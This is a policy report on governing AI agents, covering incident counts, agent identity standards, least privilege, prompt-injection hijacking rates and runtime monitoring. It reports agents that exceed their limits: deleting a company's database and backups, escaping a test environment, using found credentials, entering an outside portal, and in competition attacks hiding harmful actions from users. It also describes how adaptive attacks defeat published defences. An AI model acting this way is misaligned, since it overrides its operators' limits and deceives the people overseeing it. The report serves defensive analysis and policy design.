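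Which remedy would help depends on the cause. Narrower permissions would have saved PocketOS's backups but would have helped less in the UK tests, where open internet access was part of the design. US agencies have begun to treat agents that exceed their task as a separate problem. In October 2026, according to Eurasia Review, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices on "control incidents". These are significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight without an operator or attacker telling them to. The practices apply mainly to training and evaluation.

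A law that applied only to products on the market would cover the customer cases but probably miss all those in other settings, even where a developer was testing a model it also sold.

### Why incident counts differ

The most serious cases may come from developers partly because developers keep detailed records of what their agents do and face questions from outsiders. Their cybersecurity tests also push agents towards hacking, often with safeguards turned off. A company whose agent deletes a customer's file may never tell anyone. The cases therefore show that serious harm can start inside a developer, but not that developers' agents cause more harm than customers' agents do.

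Larger collections of incidents don't settle the matter, because their totals are so far apart:

- The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb, a technology news site. They include deleted databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. ITWeb does not give the database's criteria for including an incident.
- METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.
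- Manifold Security, a company that specialises in AI security, lists 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.
- Kumar and colleagues' registry has 487 records from 2022 to 2026.
- OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents, according to unnamed sources in an Axios story that Digital Trends relays in *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*.

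Much of the difference comes from what each compiler counts. OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms, which a database could record as one incident or 53. The "tens of thousands" include some ordinary internal security tests. Kumar and colleagues count a whole campaign as one record, but also include flaws that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone.

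Of the 202 records Kumar and colleagues drew from real attacks or from failures without an attacker, 179 involved actual harm. Of the 285 drawn from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, only 5 did. The overall share of harmful incidents therefore depends heavily on how much researchers publish. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved actual harm, but the share rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading either percentage as a failure rate, since nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

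The registry is also weak evidence that requiring human approval reduces harm. In it, 54% of records on fully autonomous agents involved actual harm, against 8% for agents that had to ask a person before acting. But the latter appear almost entirely in researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve actual harm whatever the agent's design. Only two records on these agents came from real attacks or from failures without an attacker.

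The registry is more useful for showing what kinds of failure occur. It contains 92 failures without any attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm. A well-known set of 1,054 agent hijacking tests covers no such failures. A hospital that tested its purchasing agent only against hijacking would not learn whether the agent might wipe the stock records by mistake.

Incident lists that rely on company disclosures can also make the more open companies look worse. METR took 21 of its incidents from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

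When companies disclose incidents, they often do so late and with little detail. Manifold found a median delay of 70 days between an agent's first action and the disclosure. OpenAI first acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, ten days after the attack began, but the public learned of the Medicare breach only after 98 days. Only 24% of the disclosures on Manifold's list fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. So for most incidents, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the agent had been given too much permission or had exceeded its task.

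### What surveys of deployers add

Surveys can reach organisations that never publish their incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals online in September and November 2025. In *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), it reported that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions and 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

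Both figures are vague. In the summary of the full report, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), the 53% figure is for agents exceeding permissions "occasionally or sometimes", which could mean opening a single folder without permission. The announcement does not define a security incident, so a blocked login might count the same as a stolen database.

The survey's sponsor, Zenity, also had an interest in the result because it sells security software for AI agents. It helped write the questions, although the alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. Zenity's chief executive says in the announcement that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He appears to have counted everyone except the 8% who answered that their agents never exceed permissions, which would include organizations that had seen only one violation.

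Five days later the alliance published a second survey, in which 65% of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year. Another security company, Token Security, commissioned it, and 418 people responded, as Salivio (2026) reports in *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*. The gap between 47% and 65% is too wide to be chance, because random samples of these sizes from the same population would differ by more than about 6.5 percentage points only one time in twenty. The surveys must have reached different kinds of organisation, asked different questions or covered different periods, so it would be unwise to quote either figure as the national rate.

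The true figure could also be higher than either survey suggests, because some respondents who reported no incident may have missed one. In the Zenity survey, only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or no confidence.

The surveys suggest that many deployers have trouble keeping agents within their permissions, but provide little evidence about whether the consequences are serious enough to concern a security agency. Response times are still useful for designing rules. In the Zenity survey, 58% of respondents said that detecting and responding to an incident took five hours or longer, whereas PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Limiting the agent's access would help far more than an alarm in a case like that.

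### Use behind closed doors

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. A week earlier, in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026), he had called on the government to evaluate the systemic failures involved, with a view to regulation. The Medicare and Hugging Face cases support extending safeguards beyond public releases, since the Medicare agent was doing research for its developer and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had never been released.

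One reply is that frontier rules already cover these developers, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act require quarterly risk summaries and reviews of internal use. Only a few companies train frontier models, and regulators know who they are. On this view, a law on deployed agents would be poorly suited to a problem inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

The reply is right about who should bear the duty, but these duties fit the incidents poorly. They concern catastrophic risk, whereas the Medicare breach exposed no confidential patient data. A confidential summary sent to an American state regulator would not have warned the Australian government that an agent had entered its portal. Quarterly reporting is also slow. OpenAI's agents showed the first signs of trouble in May and attacked another company in July, and both events could fall between two summaries.

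Internal use may also grow. *AI Behind Closed Doors* argued in 2025 that developers have incentives to keep more of their strongest systems in-house as they race towards artificial general intelligence, and that the chance to regulate this might soon pass. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The government would learn more about what happens inside the companies, but disclosure alone would not keep a test away from live systems.

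Legislators could add the missing duties to the frontier laws by requiring developers to isolate their tests properly and promptly warn outsiders whose systems an agent enters. Neither duty would have helped PocketOS, where the agent could reach the database because of how someone had set up its access. A rule to prevent that would have to apply to the companies that build and deploy agents.

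## Identifying and registering agents

Rules for the companies that build and deploy agents are hard to enforce if nobody can tell whose agent did what. When the hospital's purchasing agent orders gloves with an employee's password, the supplier's records show only the employee's account. An agent identifier, a verifiable credential that ties an agent to the party responsible for it, would give the supplier more to go on. It has to establish five things:

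- which agent is placing the order, down to the running copy
- who answers for it (the hospital group)
- on whose behalf it acts (an officer in the purchasing department)
- what it may do, such as buying gloves for up to $5,000
- when that authority ends

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. An attached "agent card" would hold further information about the agent. Later that year, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggested giving each instance of an AI system its own ID, even a single chat session. It compared this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also leads to information about other 747s. It argued that IDs were most warranted where a system could have a large impact, for example by making financial transactions, as the hospital's agent does with every order.

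Chan and other co-authors returned to the idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which focuses more on what happens after something goes wrong. An operating system uses process IDs to restrict one misbehaving program without stopping the rest. With agent IDs, a supplier could likewise block one faulty copy of the purchasing agent and keep accepting the hospital's other orders.

### One order, step by step

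No single standard covers the whole order, but the hospital, the vendor and the supplier could combine several that already exist:

1. The purchasing officer logs in and authorises the agent to buy gloves for up to $5,000. OpenID Connect, a standard for confirming who has logged in, covers the officer's identity.
2. The vendor's system checks which program is running and gives it a cryptographic identity that the hospital's server can verify. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software, does this without anyone lending the agent a password.
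3. The hospital's server issues a token, a small signed file that is valid for ten minutes. It names the agent, the officer, the supplier and the spending limit. OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access, sets out how to issue and use such tokens.
4. The supplier verifies the signature with the hospital's public key. It also checks that the token is meant for this supplier, has not expired and covers the order.
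5. Both sides log the order with the token's number. If 9,000 boxes arrive instead of 900, the hospital can trace the mistake to one copy of the agent and one officer's instruction.
6. The hospital revokes the credential when the order is complete, or earlier if something looks wrong. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, could also remove the agent's identity elsewhere.

The supplier's check works only if the supplier already has a reason to trust the hospital's server. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) separates local identifiers, which distinguish AI systems within one organisation, from global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet. A local name such as "purchasing-agent-47" means nothing to a supplier. The paper therefore suggests linking each global identifier to a local one, so the hospital's identity provider can confirm to outsiders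 that the agent exists.

Revoking a token is also difficult. A supplier that checks signatures with a stored key does not contact the hospital during the order, so it would not learn that the hospital had cancelled the token. The supplier could check every token with the hospital, but then orders would fail whenever the hospital's server was down. Short expiry times avoid this problem and limit how long a cancelled token stays usable, but they do little against fast mistakes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would have finished well within the life of a ten-minute token.

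### NIST's identity project

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed to show how companies could apply these standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to build an example system from commercially available technology. The system would identify agents, control their access, link them to the people who delegated authority to them, log their actions and track the data they read.

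The concept paper left the hardest design choices open. NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. It also asked how to apply least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

Booth and colleagues limited the first phase to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over the agent and the systems it uses. They put off dealing with outside agents from untrusted sources. The hospital could use such guidance to manage its agent's access to the stock database, but a supplier receiving orders from unfamiliar buyers would get much less help.

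The comment period closed on 2 April. The centre received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, quoted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them. NIST has since decided to cover consumer agents as well. It has also published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

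In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* described how companies and individuals were setting up agents. Many people shared their own passwords with agents, or provided long-lived keys that gave access to far more than the task required. The post argued that each agent should instead have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system operating it.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. In March, the OpenID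 Foundation's AI identity group had similarly told NIST that agents need detailed results from identity systems that are still maturing (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

The project will end with a practice guide containing example designs and lessons from NIST's laboratories. The guide should make identifiers easier to adopt, but it cannot require a hospital to issue them or a supplier to check them.

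### Credentials, inventories and public registers

Proposals to "register" agents can mean different things. A credential accompanies the agent and informs a decision about one action. An inventory is an organisation's list of the agents it runs. A public register is a list, kept by a government or another central body, in which outsiders can look up agents or the companies responsible for them.

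| | Main use | Main costs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credential** | Checking an order before accepting it | Identity servers, key management, connections to each supplier | The hospital, its agent and perhaps the officer, to each supplier |
| **Inventory** | Finding, reviewing and switching off the hospital's own agents | Staff time to find agents and keep the list current | Little to outsiders, unless a regulator requests it or a thief steals it |
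| **Public register** | Finding out who is responsible for an unfamiliar agent | A registrar, checks on entries, updates from every registrant | Potentially which agents a hospital uses, to competitors and attackers |

The hospital needs an inventory even if no supplier asks for a credential. A useful entry would record the agent's owner, the model it runs on, the accounts it can access and the date of its last review. Finding all the agents is the difficult part. NIST notes that a central record is hard to keep when employees run agents on their own computers. An agent that uses its owner's account may not show up as a separate user.

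The cost of a public register depends heavily on what counts as one agent. Suppose the vendor sells its purchasing agent to 200 hospital groups, and each group starts it 50 times a day. A register of products would contain one entry for the agent, and a register of deployments would contain 200. A register of every running instance would gain 3.65 million entries a year (200 × 50 × 365), most of them out of date within minutes. The single product entry would be cheap, but it would not show a supplier whether a particular hospital had authorised an order.

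Registering deployments is the most practical of these options, though it requires a way to distinguish agents from other software. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that extending IDs to all software could be infeasible because traditional programs do not have IDs. A register limited to agents with access to payments, patient records or critical systems would be smaller and easier to justify.

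There is a reasonable case for some central record. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that governments could use statistics based on identifiers to see how widely agents operate in high-risk settings. But a regulator could collect those figures confidentially, without publishing a list of the software each hospital uses. The public part of the record could contain only the responsible company and an emergency contact. Senator Mark Warner's draft register is one American attempt at central registration.

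Even a good register would not have been enough to alert Australia to the Medicare breach. The portal's owner would first have had to notice the agent, and the agent would have had to carry an identifier traceable to OpenAI.

### Agents that evade or misuse identification

An attacker has no reason to give an agent a credential that leads back to its owner. The usual reply is that suppliers can refuse agents without one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* considers this plausible for services that expect only agents or receive them through a dedicated channel, but harder for services that also deal with people and ordinary software. NIST warns that companies may struggle to tell a consumer's agent from the consumer, especially if the agent has the consumer's password.

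The supplier could require proof of authority for every large order, so it would not need to determine whether a person or an agent placed it. This would work for a supplier with a controlled checkout, but it would not stop an agent that bypasses the checkout by exploiting a software flaw.

A stolen credential presents a different problem, because the supplier sees a genuine credential but the wrong party is using it. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, and NIST reports that people often leave these tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

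A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession can stop many of these thefts. It ties the token to a private key that the agent must use to sign each request, so a thief who copies only the token cannot sign requests. In September NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

None of this protects the hospital from agent hijacking. A hijacked agent that orders gloves to a false address still signs the request with its own key, so the request passes the supplier's identity checks. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues more generally that an identity layer shows who is making a request but not whether to grant it. The hospital could reduce the risk by writing the permitted delivery address into the token, which an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows. The limit on the agent's authority would then stop the false order, and the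 identifier would only carry that limit.

Copies and sub-agents make it harder to say which agent acted. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, planned to extend its risk framework to agents but concluded that agents needed a separate one, partly because anyone can create an agent without a standard process for issuing credentials and then copy it at scale. If two copies of the purchasing agent share a credential and both order gloves, the hospital cannot tell from the token which copy placed the duplicate order. Giving each copy its own key when it starts would solve this for copies that the vendor launches, but not for an unauthorised copy that includes the original's key.

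Suppose the purchasing agent asks a price-comparison agent for help, and that agent contacts the supplier. The supplier may see only the second agent's credential, and nothing about the officer or the $5,000 limit. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry the original authorisation along the chain and help ensure that each agent passes on less authority than it received. The comparison agent could then read prices but not place an order. The record would stop at the first company in the chain that doesn't support the scheme.

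An identifier can also become misleading while remaining valid. Kantara uses the term "identity drift" for cases where an agent's capabilities change but its trust and authorisation levels stay the same. For example, the vendor might add a code-writing tool to an agent that the hospital approved only for comparing prices. Kantara also warns of identities that remain after an organisation retires an agent. The hospital can address both problems by tying credentials to its inventory, so that a major change triggers a new approval and retirement cancels the agent's access.

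### Privacy and competition

Identifying an agent often means identifying a person. Flanagan (2026) raises this concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. She asks why people want to identify agents and what identification means for the people the agents act for.

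Identifying agents poses a modest privacy risk when a hospital's agent buys gloves, but a much greater one when a patient's personal agent buys medicines. If the agent used one permanent identifier everywhere, pharmacies and other shops could combine their records and work out the patient's condition. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

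An identity provider can give each shop a different identifier for the same user, as OpenID Connect already allows, and keep the link between them private. Shops then can't use the identifier to match their records on a user, but investigators with legal authority could still ask the provider who was responsible for an agent. The provider would, however, hold a sensitive record of where each user's agent goes. For personal agents, a law would therefore need to limit how long providers keep those records and who may obtain them.

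One objection to agent IDs is that whoever decides which identifiers are acceptable could use that power to exclude competitors. For example, an online marketplace that sells medical supplies and offers its own purchasing agent could accept only credentials from its own identity service, or require a certificate that the small vendor of a hospital's agent cannot afford. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicts that companies will ask for more information through IDs, including certification, as agents take on more complex roles. These requests could keep out commercial rivals as well as unsafe agents.

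Marketplaces need some power to refuse agents, since they deal with the fraud and failed orders. Identifiers could help smaller vendors, because a marketplace that can't tell one outside agent from another may block them all. That benefit depends on fair terms of access. A law could require marketplaces to accept any credential that meets a published standard, apply the same tests to their own agents, and give reasons when they refuse another company's. Someone independent would still have to hear disputes, because a marketplace can nearly always offer a security reason for shutting out a rival. A law that required agents to carry identifiers but left acceptance entirely to the marketplaces would give the largest ones a new way to exclude competitors.

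## Limiting what agents are allowed to do

A supplier can verify that an order comes from a hospital's purchasing agent, but the order could still be ruinous. The harm an agent can do depends on its capability, which is what the model and scaffold could accomplish without restrictions, and its authority, which is what its accounts, permissions and spending limits let it do.

Frontier controls act mainly on capability, which the hospital cannot change, but it can change the agent's authority. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a submission to CAISI from the think tank CNAS, argue that two agents built on the same model can pose radically different risks depending on how organisations deploy them. However, authority can depend partly on capability, because a capable agent may acquire authority that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's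 agents did when they found working Hugging Face credentials.

### Five limits on the purchasing agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the United States, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, includes a scenario similar to the hospital's. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

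Least privilege would leave such an attacker with much less to exploit. The hospital's agent needs to read stock levels, create orders and pay suppliers, but it doesn't need to delete stock records, open patients' files or change a supplier's bank details. The six agencies also recommend checking permissions at each request, because an attacker can exploit an approval that the system granted at start-up and never reviewed. For high-impact actions, they advise issuing credentials only at the moment of use. The agent should never be able to widen its own permissions.

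The hospital could apply the same rule to each part of the job by using separate accounts. One agent could read suppliers' websites but have no access to money. A second agent would hold the payment account but never open a web page, and would receive only a product code, quantity, price and supplier number. If a hostile page hijacked the first agent, that agent could not pay anyone, but it could still pass on a false price, so the hospital would need to check prices against its contracts.

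Isolation restricts which systems an agent can reach. The hospital could run the agent on a server that connects only to the stock database, the suppliers' sites and the payment service. The agencies advise keeping logs where agents cannot write to them. Backups need the same protection; PocketOS's coding agent deleted the company's backups along with its database. But isolation depends on the software that enforces it, and that software can fail. The agents in the Hugging Face attack escaped from an environment that OpenAI had meant to contain them.

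Spending limits should cover the daily total as well as each order. If the hospital caps each order at $5,000 and starts the agent 50 times a day to place one order each time, a hijacked agent could spend $250,000 in a day within the cap. Adding a daily cap of $20,000 would limit the loss to that amount. The payment service should enforce both caps, because an attacker may be able to override a limit that is written only in the agent's instructions by giving it new ones.

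Human approval is most useful for actions that nobody can undo. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to news reports of an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval, and it could not reverse the removal.

The agencies recommend that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. The hospital would have to base this decision on each action's consequences, since the same click can cancel an order for gloves or for blood products. The hospital can reorder gloves the next day, but it may not be able to replace the blood before an operation.

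### How hijacking works

Agent hijacking works because the scaffold generally combines the developer's instructions with emails, web pages and other material into a single input, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts are commands and which are data. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes hijacking as the latest form of an old computer security problem, in which a system follows instructions that an attacker has placed in data.

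In its best-known measurement, now dated, CAISI tested agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and published the results in January 2025. The test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich in which an agent works on an ordinary task and encounters a planted attack. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against this model, using some of the tasks for development and the rest for testing. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

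The rise from 11% to 81% is still a useful warning about testing, though it doesn't show how safe today's agents are. The model had looked robust only against attacks that its developer could have prepared for. Hayum and colleagues cite similar evidence from Nasr and others, who broke 12 published defences more than 90% of the time by adapting their attacks to each one. The original tests of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

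In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues analysed a larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, most of them released in 2025. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

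An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and also hid it from the user. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about an urgent contract deadline as read, then gave its user a normal-looking summary of the inbox. If a hijacked agent pays a fraudster, the hospital loses the money whether or not the agent hides the payment, so the rate of harmful actions, hidden or not, matters more here. That rate was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% for the more robust models.

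However, competitors had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and warn against using these rates to measure security in real deployments.

The competition has continued with newer models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds in 2026, the latest in August. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that a more capable model is not always harder to hijack, so buyers can use such comparisons.

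### From one document to two hundred

A low success rate adds up over many hostile documents, just as it does when a model retries a task. If each hostile document has a probability *p* of hijacking the agent, and the agent reads *n* of them independently, then:

**chance of at least one hijack = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Success rate per hostile document | 10 documents | 200 documents | 1,000 documents |
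|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | over 99.99% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |

If attacks hidden in documents succeed 5% of the time, an agent that reads 200 hostile documents is almost certain to follow at least one. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance falls to 18%, which is still too high for an agent with unlimited access to a hospital's money.

The formula counts only hostile documents, but most suppliers' pages are harmless. If one page in a thousand contained an attack, the agent would have to read about 200,000 pages to meet 200 attacks. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which repeated attempts often aren't. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose only from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance, all five attacks would almost certainly have succeeded. The table therefore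 overstates the danger from one attacker who keeps reposting the same text, and fits better when many attackers try different methods.

A better model makes a hijack less likely, while permissions limit the damage if one succeeds. The $20,000 daily limit caps the hospital's loss at the same amount whether one attack in 20 succeeds or one in 1,000. The hospital benefits from the cap even if it misjudges the success rate, which matters because that rate can jump from 11% to 81% after a few people develop new attacks.

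However, each hospital's cap covers only that hospital. If 200 hospital groups use the vendor's agent and the same attack works on all of them, the combined loss could reach $4 million a day without exceeding any hospital's cap. This is realistic because Dziemian and colleagues found that a single participant's attack template worked, with small changes, in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Cancelled deliveries across 200 groups would be far more serious than the lost money. The vendor can limit them better than any one hospital can, for example by capping cancellations across all its customers.

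### Checking where information came from

Permissions can also depend on where information comes from. Hayum and colleagues describe a design in which one model plans the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted, and ordinary code then locks those steps in place. For the hospital, the plan might be to check stock, compare prices, place an order and pay. Hidden text on a supplier's page could not add a step that emails the stock records to a stranger.

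A hijacked agent could still change the details within a step, such as the delivery address. CaMeL, a system from Debenedetti and colleagues, deals with this by recording where each value came from. The hospital could require every delivery address to come from its own list of sites. CaMeL's code would then block any order with an address the agent took from a supplier's page. Hijacking the agent wouldn't remove this rule, because no language model enforces it.

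Someone has to write the rules, though, and a missing rule leaves a gap. Some information is also hard to check with a rule. Code can compare an address with a list, but it can't easily tell whether a hostile page has distorted the agent's written summary of a supplier's reliability. Hayum and colleagues recommend human review for this kind of information.

### Who has to follow the standards

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to promote industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security. Hayum and colleagues urged it to encourage developers to separate trusted from untrusted inputs, use several layers of defence and test against attackers who adapt. NIST's output since then includes its October principles on agent identity and its voluntary practices on control incidents. No rule requires hospitals or vendors to follow any of these standards,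 recommendations or practices.

NIST is also drafting control overlays for agents. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular technology, so that a broad requirement such as "limit access" becomes specific measures for an agent and its tools. Federal agencies, unlike private hospitals, already have to use the catalogue for most of their systems, so the overlays have a clearer route to becoming binding inside government than new principles would.

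The six agencies' guidance is also voluntary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released it on 1 May, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to consult it when they use agents for cyber defence. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. They acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature.

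Voluntary guidance can become binding when someone with bargaining power demands it, most directly through government procurement. Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood, in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a May 2026 brief from the America First Policy Institute, point out that the 2026 defence authorisation act already directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI and impose requirements on contractors. They want the framework to start with model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, but the act also calls for a policy that covers hijacking. They identify two weaknesses: the act sets no specific timeline for the standards, and it applies only to companies that supply the Pentagon. Still, a vendor that had to meet the standards for a military hospital might sell the same version to civilian ones.

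Private contracts work in a similar way. The hospital could require its vendor to follow a NIST overlay, keep the payment account separate and retest the agent whenever the underlying model changes. If the vendor failed, the hospital could claim for breach of contract. A small hospital may lack the leverage to get these terms, but hospitals that buy together could insist on them.

An insurer could charge more or refuse cover if an agent lacks its own account or a daily spending limit. This would reach hospitals that never sell to the government. Insurers would need to know which measures reduce losses, but the incident data are still poor.

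All three routes work best with requirements that an outsider can check. For example, an auditor can determine whether an agent is able to delete backups. A rule that refers to "low-risk tasks" is much harder to enforce, because the hospital and its insurer could disagree over whether buying surgical gloves counts as one.

### What the limits cost

An agent that asks for approval too often can make the approval worthless. If the purchasing agent runs 50 times a day and asks permission for six steps each time, an employee has to review 300 requests, which takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. The employee will probably start approving them without reading. Crovitz and colleagues warn of this tendency to defer to the machine, known as automation bias, and note that the cost of human review grows with the number of agents. Asking too rarely is also a problem. Hayum and colleagues write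 that an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval creates "an illusion of oversight".

The hospital could require an employee's approval only for new suppliers, large payments and cancelled medical deliveries, and rely on automatic limits for the rest. The approval screen should show the payee, amount and address directly from the order. If the employee sees only the agent's description, a hijacked agent can hide what it changed, as many did in the competition.

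Limits also make agents less useful. An agent that can visit only approved suppliers' sites will never find a cheaper supplier elsewhere, and one that must follow a fixed plan cannot adapt when a delivery falls through. Hayum and colleagues observe that many economically valuable uses require agents to deal with untrusted websites and data. The agencies' advice to stick to low-risk tasks would rule out some of these uses. For the hospital, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent read any supplier's site but pay only suppliers that an employee has approved. This would slow purchases from new suppliers somewhat, with very little effect on purchases from existing ones.

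Crovitz and colleagues build on Mahmood's argument that clear security standards would speed up adoption. They quote CAISI's view that security concerns "hinder adoption today" in US government agencies. They favour voluntary guidance for ordinary deployers, based on technical limits such as least privilege and isolation, and stricter measures for high-stakes settings.

Crovitz and colleagues' argument is persuasive for organisations that have held back from using agents because they don't know what security is adequate. A hospital's board could approve a purchasing agent more easily if it had a recognised list of controls to check. But evidence that security worries delay adoption does not show that every standard would speed it up. A standard that required human approval for each step would add the same burdens that Crovitz and colleagues criticise.

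Another objection is that products change faster than standards can be written. This is a serious problem for tests of particular hijacking attacks, as the CAISI results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet illustrate, but less serious for rules about permissions. Computer scientists set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, and a rule that a purchasing agent may not delete backups will make as much sense for next year's model as for this one. Standards bodies could therefore settle the permission rules first and update the hijacking tests more often.

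## Monitoring agents, reporting incidents and shutting agents down

Permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, but someone still has to notice the hijacking and stop the agent. Suppose the hospital lets its purchasing agent cancel orders without approval. At 9:02 one morning, the agent opens a supplier's web page that contains hidden instructions to cancel all open orders with other suppliers. The agent cancels one order every ten seconds, and by 9:04 it has cancelled all 12, which were for gloves, syringes and dressings.

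An identity check would not catch this, because the agent's credential is valid. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, responded to CAISI's request for advice with *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which proposes a separate layer of oversight for such cases. It would detect when a running agent departs from its authorised purpose and then intervene. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the combination respondents to the same request recommended most was least privilege, isolation and "runtime governance", meaning controls on an agent while it works.

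### From log to alert

To detect the cancellations and explain them afterwards, the hospital needs a detailed log. For each step, a useful log would record:

- the time, the running copy of the agent and the credential it used
- the employee's instruction and the versions of the model and scaffold
- the page or document that the agent had just read
- the exact command sent to a tool, and the tool's reply
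- any approval an employee gave, and any action a rule blocked

The software that runs the tools should write this log, since a hijacked agent may hide what it did. The log also has to include what the agent read. Otherwise the hospital would find 12 cancellations but could not tell whether the agent had been hijacked or had misread an instruction.

An alert requires a rule about what counts as unusual. If the agent normally cancels two orders a week, the rule could be three cancellations within ten minutes. The third cancellation, 20 seconds after the first, triggers the alert, but an employee who opens it 15 minutes later will find all 12 orders cancelled. If the same rule also suspends the agent's permission to cancel, nine orders remain in place. But the suspension will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, for example when a supplier goes bankrupt and the hospital needs to cancel everything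 at once.

The Foundation for American Innovation also suggests exploring "risk budgets", which limit an agent's total exposure over a long task. The hospital might give the agent 100 points a day and deduct one point for an ordinary order and 30 for a cancellation. The agent could then make at most three cancellations before an employee had to step in, even if it spread them over the day to avoid the ten-minute rule.

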